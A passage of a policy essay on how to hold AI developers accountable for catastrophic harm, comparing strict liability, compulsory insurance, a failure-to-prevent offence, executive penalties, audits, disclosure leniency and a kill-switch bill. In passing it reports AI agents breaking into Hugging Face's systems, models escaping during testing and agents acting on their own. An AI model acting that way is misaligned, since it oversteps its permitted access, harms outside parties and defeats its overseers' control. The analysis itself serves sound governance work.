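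Selection makes this worse, because people who think the danger is high are less likely to take or keep a job building such models. If ten companies each estimate the risk honestly and decide separately whether to build a model, the most optimistic company may build it even if the average estimate is high enough to justify stopping. Everyone then bears the risk.

Executives who do believe in the danger may still have more to gain than other people. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would be a loss of 1,000 for anyone. Success would be worth 50 to an ordinary citizen and 200 to the executive, who would also gain wealth and fame. The expected value of building the model is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55 for the citizen and 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80 for the executive. Only the executive would want to build it, even though a catastrophe would harm them both equally.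 In Jackson and Morelli's terms, the executive has a bias of 4, because the executive's ratio of gain to loss is four times the citizen's.

Rivals weaken the restraint further. If other companies would build the model anyway, stopping might lower the risk only from 10% to 9%. That reduction is worth 10 to the executive, so even a private gain of 20 from winning the race, worth 18 after allowing for the risk, would be enough reason to continue. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the forefront. If that is right, a careful company could increase the danger by stopping. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, and each company that continues gives the others another reason to do the same.

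The votes on conscription suggest that shared danger might influence leaders more than this reasoning implies. Members of Congress with draft-age sons were less likely to support the draft, even though one vote seldom decided the result and most men who served came home. But they usually gave up little by voting against the draft. An AI executive who stopped work on the most powerful models would give up much of the company's business, and the board could replace them with someone willing to continue.

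## Which accountability designs the evidence supports for AI

Since 2025, American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed many ways to make AI companies answer for the harm they cause, and more proposals followed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December, so nobody knows how they would work on AI. But each relies on assumptions about how people behave when they could face consequences, and the evidence on bankers, doctors and rulers bears on those assumptions.

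### Strict liability for catastrophes

State legislators had been moving away from liability. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several states turned towards transparency rules partly because of the controversy over California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, returns to liability. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it as a model bill for any state to adopt.

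Under the ARCH Act, a developer would owe damages for a catastrophe that its model caused, however careful it had been. The Act covers models from developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations in a training run. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several developers contributed to the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them, and that company would have to recover the others' shares itself. Deployers would owe nothing under the Act, and developers could not use contracts to shift liability to them. Illinois's stalled SB 3444 would have protected a careless developer once a disaster killed 100 people, the same death toll at which the ARCH Act would increase the developer's liability.

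Most of this exposure would fall on shareholders. The Act excludes passive investors and any board members who don't manage the company's AI work day to day, but its definition of a developer might include a founder who controls the company and directs its training runs.

Evidence from banking supports this design, since bankers were generally more careful when the law gave them more to lose. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when they have no access to the evidence inside the developer's labs.

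The main weakness is that a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it causes. The ARCH Act would not solve this problem because it does not require developers to carry insurance.

Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticised SB 3444, has proposed a partial solution. Slabe (2026) reports in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Weil compares building the most advanced models to keeping wild animals, for which owners are strictly liable. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also argued that courts should award extra damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of an accident too large for anyone to pay for.

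For example, suppose a weakness in a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $50 million of harm. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident would cost the developer $5 million on average. To make the developer also pay for the expected loss from the catastrophe, a court would have to add $10 billion to the award, since a 10% chance of paying $10 billion costs $1 billion on average.

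American courts might not allow this. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's actual loss, and here they would be 200 times the loss. At nine times the loss, punitive damages would cost the developer $45 million on average, less than 5% of the risk it had created.

Weil's proposal also works only if someone sues. Slabe points out that Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI and instead worked with it to repair the damage. That was a sensible choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry, but it meant that no court got to consider what the accident revealed. Extra damages would also give developers a reason to hide accidents, because disclosing a $50 million accident could cost them $10 billion.

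Congress has several narrower proposals. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers for defective AI systems. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, but the deployer could still be liable for misusing or altering the system. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). People could sue under either bill without waiting for a catastrophe.

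### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong, while it still has the money. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million safety measure would lower the risk from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability alone, the company can lose at most $10 billion, so the measure saves it an expected $100 million and the company skips it. If the law requires $50 billion of insurance, a fair premium falls from $1 billion to $500 million when the company adopts the measure. The measure then saves the company more than it costs, provided the insurer can tell that it works.

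The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs insurance for American nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. Each plant must carry about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, the owners of every American reactor would have to contribute, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act limits liability to this total, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses.

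Congress passed the Act to get nuclear plants built. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that utilities largely refused to build them without affordable insurance, so the government reduced the utilities' exposure. AI companies have not needed such encouragement, so a country that copied the insurance requirement could leave out the limit on liability.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds, encouragingly, that nuclear insurers work hard to price the risk at each reactor even though serious accidents are so rare. But policy limits protect insurers from the worst losses, so the judgment-proof problem moves from the company to its insurer. An insurer that can lose at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

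Japanese law made nuclear reactor operators liable without limit, whether or not they were careless, but required only 120 billion yen of insurance per site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed 10 trillion yen, and the state had to provide the money and take control of the operator, TEPCO. Unlimited liability also did not make TEPCO cautious enough. In 2008 its engineers estimated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but managers put off building defences.

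Shared insurance also gives American reactor owners a reason to care how the others behave, because each owner may have to pay for accidents at other companies' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and pressure weak ones. Joseph Rees described the arrangement in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. A similar pool for AI would make each developer share the cost of its rivals' carelessness, although developers would be reluctant to let rivals see their models.

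AI risks would also be harder to insure than nuclear risks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident. A reactor stays in one place and its radiation can be measured, whereas thousands of companies may use the same AI model, so one flaw could harm all of them at once. Each new model also makes the record of the last one less useful for setting premiums. Compulsory insurance therefore looks promising for accidents costing up to tens of billions of dollars, but not for the worst ones.

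### A crime of failing to prevent harm

A company can't normally commit a crime unless a person did, and an AI agent isn't legally a person. Slabe proposes a new offence to fill this gap. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set level and that the company developed and deployed it. Using the system inside the company would count as deployment, so the offence would cover models that escape during testing. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

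Slabe borrowed this structure from a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty of a crime if someone acting for it commits fraud and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. A convicted AI company might have to withdraw a model or accept supervision as well as pay a fine. Conviction would also hurt its executives' careers, even if none of them went to court.

The offence combines outcome and process accountability, because harm triggers prosecution but the verdict depends on the quality of the company's precautions. In principle, a careful but unlucky company would not be convicted. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the meaning of a conviction and discourage useful work.

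A jury would judge the precautions after hearing about the disaster. Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that knowing the outcome would make the precautions seem less reasonable, so Slabe may be too optimistic in saying that a responsible developer would have little to worry about. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing standards in advance, though developers might then do only what the standards required. The company's own records are better evidence, because warnings that its staff gave before the accident can't be the product of hindsight.

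Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Prosecuting operators makes sense when they have removed safeguards or ignored warnings. But a small business that uses an agent as instructed usually can't detect a hidden flaw in the model, so the threat of prosecution might stop the business from using agents at all and make the agents no safer.

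### Named executives and reclaimed pay

American law already lets prosecutors charge executives for some failures they didn't know about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to show that he had taken part in the violation, but he could have avoided conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

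A rule for AI could name the executive responsible for each model's safety, as Britain's Senior Managers Regime does for banks. The evidence that personal exposure makes bankers careful is fairly good, but it comes mainly from bankers who stood to lose their own fortunes. Directors' insurance would have to exclude the penalties, or the executive would hardly notice them.

Raising a penalty beyond what a person can pay adds little deterrence. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen for failing to protect the Fukushima plant, though none of them could have paid more than a tiny fraction of it. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

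Prison is a stronger threat, but it might do more harm than good. In Kedziora and Stone's model, severe punishment for failure leads people to ignore what they know. An executive who could go to prison after any serious accident may refuse to approve a useful model, or may hide an accident that has already happened. Severe penalties could also drive careful people out of the job and leave it to those who worry less. Slabe notes that officers can face up to 25 years in prison under Australian workplace manslaughter laws, but only where negligence causes a death.

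These objections are weaker when the offence is lying to a regulator or destroying evidence, because an executive can always choose not to do either, regardless of luck. The evidence therefore supports prison for deliberate concealment, and fines and industry bans for carelessness.

Naming a responsible person also makes it easier to find a scapegoat. A company could give the duty to a safety officer who has no power to delay a release, then dismiss that officer after an accident, much as some leaders have replaced their foreign ministers after a failed war. The defence in *Park* would protect an officer who really was powerless. The law could go further and assign the duty to whoever can stop a release, who in many companies is the chief executive.

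Companies could also hold back part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel or reclaim it if something went wrong. Executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers kept fortunes after their banks collapsed, which is a strong argument for doing so. But the threat of losing a bonus only slightly reduces the temptation to take risks that rarely end in disaster. If launching a model on time brings a $20 million bonus and carries a 2% chance of disaster, that threat lowers the bonus's expected value only to $19.6 million.

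Cancelling an executive's bonus for ignoring or hiding a warning would work better than cancelling it after a disaster, because this behavior is more common than disasters and within the executive's control. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) found that American companies that adopted rules for reclaiming pay after accounting errors manipulated their accounts less, but turned to other ways of raising short-term profits, such as spending less on research. Similarly, an AI company that reclaimed pay only after reported incidents might end up with fewer reports.

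### Outside auditors and government testers

Auditors can find a danger before it harms anyone. With audits, developers risk losing a launch or permission to sell a model, which may frighten them more than a lawsuit years later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create such checks. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

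| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | If it seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Every advanced model would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | If it was dangerous, but without binding federal safety standards |
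| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | Only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under the act, evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. The government could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could adopt stricter rules. The government's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

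The most serious objection to audits is that nobody yet knows how to do them properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework because its audits and tests for severe risks relied on methods that did not exist. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, accepts this but argues that licensing private testers would attract the money and talent needed to develop them. That seems plausible over several years, but until then an approval could give false reassurance, as a fairness opinion can when a company is sold.

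Who pays the auditor also matters. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But evaluators would still know that they might lose the next contract if their report was harsh. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers assigned some factories a randomly chosen auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

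This is strong evidence because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. The finding about auditors' incentives probably applies to AI, since AI evaluators would also be tempted to please their clients. But pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of a new model, and an honest auditor with poor tests may still miss that danger. The White House has asked leading developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Assigning those auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would make that request more useful.

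### Useful work that liability might prevent

Developers earn only part of the value their models create. Suppose a model would be worth $100 billion to its users and $10 billion to its developer, and would cause an expected $20 billion of harm. The benefits of releasing it far exceed the harm, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $10 billion and so would not release it.

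Something like this happened with vaccines. By the mid-1980s, American families were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American manufacturers stopped making it, and the third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without a lawsuit.

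The studies of company research and investment banks also suggest that liability can discourage some useful risks. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

The ARCH Act partly avoids the problem by covering only catastrophes. But it adds up all the deaths that a developer's models cause over any 12 months. A model that gave medical advice to hundreds of millions of people could easily contribute to 100 deaths a year while saving thousands of lives, and the developer would get no credit for the lives saved. Limiting the Act to single events would remove much of this objection.

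The case against liability is weaker for dangers that could kill thousands of people at once. A vaccine manufacturer that leaves the market deprives people of protection they need now, whereas an AI developer that spends a few more months testing a model usually delays an improvement on a model they already have. The delay could still lead to deaths if the model would have sped up medical research, which is a reason to compare the benefits and risks of each kind of model rather than exempt all of them from liability.

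### Making it cheaper to own up

The evidence on war suggests that the gap between what leaders lose by stopping and what they lose by failing matters more than the severity of the penalty. For the $10 billion company in the previous section, cutting the cost of withdrawing a dangerous model from $6 billion to $2 billion would raise the gambling threshold from 40% to 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

| Cost of withdrawing the model | The company gambles if its chance of escape is above | Highest risk of disaster it accepts |
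|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 40% | 60% |
| $2 billion | 80% | 20% |

A 20% risk of causing $100 billion of harm is still far too high, but the change would do more than any increase in fines, because the company already stands to lose everything. A regulator could reduce the cost by letting a company restrict only the dangerous uses of a model, or by promising a quick decision on when the model may return. If rivals' models had the same flaw, suspending them all at once would stop customers from switching to a rival.

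If developers would lose little by withdrawing a model, they might test it less before release, a drawback similar to that of safe exile for rulers. To avoid this, the law could keep developers liable for harm already done and reduce only the penalties that depend on what they do after finding the danger.

Reporting a problem also has to cost a developer less than hiding it. If reporting a flaw would cost $200 million in lost business, and there is a 25% chance that someone else will discover it, the penalty for concealment has to be above $800 million. At those odds, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be enough only if reporting cost less than $250,000. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a federal draft from June 2026 set penalties at $1 million to $3 million, as the state laws do.

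Penalties should also keep rising with the harm. If the first serious violation brings the maximum penalty, a company has no further financial reason to prevent a second. Likewise, a company that has hidden a flaw for a month should still be better off reporting it than hiding it for another.

Competition law offers a model for rewarding disclosure. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses before an investigation begins. Nathan Miller (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose around the time of this change and later fell below its earlier level. This pattern is consistent with the policy first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, though other changes in enforcement may have contributed.

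Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. An AI developer hiding a flaw has no such partner, but its employees may know about the flaw. Protecting and rewarding employees who report it would put some of the same pressure on the developer to confess. American aviation encourages self-reporting without relying on that fear. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the mistake caused an accident or involved a crime.

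The nearest proposal for AI is Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. This rewards routine disclosure, which is useful, but a developer could publish everything required and still hide an accident. A rule based on the evidence would give the largest reduction for reporting a danger that nobody else had found, and none for reporting one that was about to become public.

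### Who can stop a model

The executive who approved a model's release may be a poor judge of whether to withdraw it, like a leader deciding whether to end a war he started. It would be safer to give someone who had no part in the approval the power to suspend the model.

An officer inside the company could stop a model, but might lose that power after using it once, as OpenAI's directors lost theirs after dismissing Sam Altman. Staff and investors who expect to gain from a model have good reason to oppose anyone who stops it. The officer would need at least a fixed term and direct access to a regulator.

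The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give an outside body, the Department of Homeland Security, the power to order anything from slowing a model to shutting it down completely. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. The bill would generally cover systems that used more than $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from those systems.

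These graduated orders are a strength, because an official who can only choose between doing nothing and a complete shutdown may wait too long. The fines are less convincing. A company that ignored a shutdown order would owe up to $20 million a day, which is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. If money were all that mattered, the larger company would do better to disobey. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this.

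A regulator can also become committed to its own decisions. Under the MONITOR Act, the government would approve each advanced model, and an official who had declared a model safe might hesitate to admit that it wasn't. In 2004, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration argued that the office that had approved the drug had too much influence over whether to withdraw it. For AI models, one office could handle approvals and another suspensions.

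An official who isn't to blame for a model's release may still be unwilling to stop it, just as many leaders who inherit a war keep fighting it. Officials who suspend a popular model may face criticism if it turns out to be safe. Officials who are blamed only for disasters may suspend too many models, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order too many scans. Judging officials on the evidence available at the time would help with both problems, as would having each suspension expire after a few weeks unless another body confirmed it.

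### Where the comparison with war fails

Leniency should work better for companies than amnesties do for rulers, because a company can go to court if the government breaks its promise, unlike a ruler who has given up power. But a promise of leniency binds only the authority that makes it, just as a warlord with a national amnesty can still face an international arrest warrant. The SAFE AI Act would let states add stronger rules, so a developer that reported an accident in return for federal leniency might still face legal action from dozens of state attorneys general.

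AI executives can also resign safely, so they are more like elected leaders than like dictators who expect to be killed if they lose power. The evidence on elected leaders mostly suggests that fear of losing office makes them cautious. The research on gambling for resurrection therefore applies more directly to a company close to bankruptcy than to a wealthy executive, though it might still apply to a founder who cares more about the company than about money. Harsh personal penalties could make executives more like dictators by giving them a reason to stay in charge so that they could control the evidence against them.

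Resignation should not end an executive's liability, because people could then approve a risky model and leave before it did any harm. If the penalty for a past decision is the same whether the executive stays or leaves, it gives them no reason to do either.

People usually know who ordered a war, but harm from AI can be much harder to trace because an attack might involve one company's model, another's software and a user who gave careless instructions. Jahangir (2026) discusses this difficulty with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, after the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own.

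A developer that expects to be traced only half the time faces half the expected penalty. Under the ARCH Act's rule, victims could claim from any developer involved without knowing whose contribution was to blame, but they would still need to know which model did the harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve records of what their models did, which may deter harm more than a larger fine would.

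Finally, some of a developer's rivals are in other countries. The ARCH Act would apply to any covered model that people could use in the state, wherever its developer was based, but a court would struggle to collect damages from a foreign company with no property there. Strict rules in one country could therefore shift some of the work abroad. Most large developers would probably accept a good deal of liability to keep access to American and European customers, but that incentive doesn't apply to a developer that serves only its home market or a government that builds models for its own use. Two countries at war can end it with a settlement that binds both, but rival AI developers have no comparable way to stop together unless their governments agree on one.
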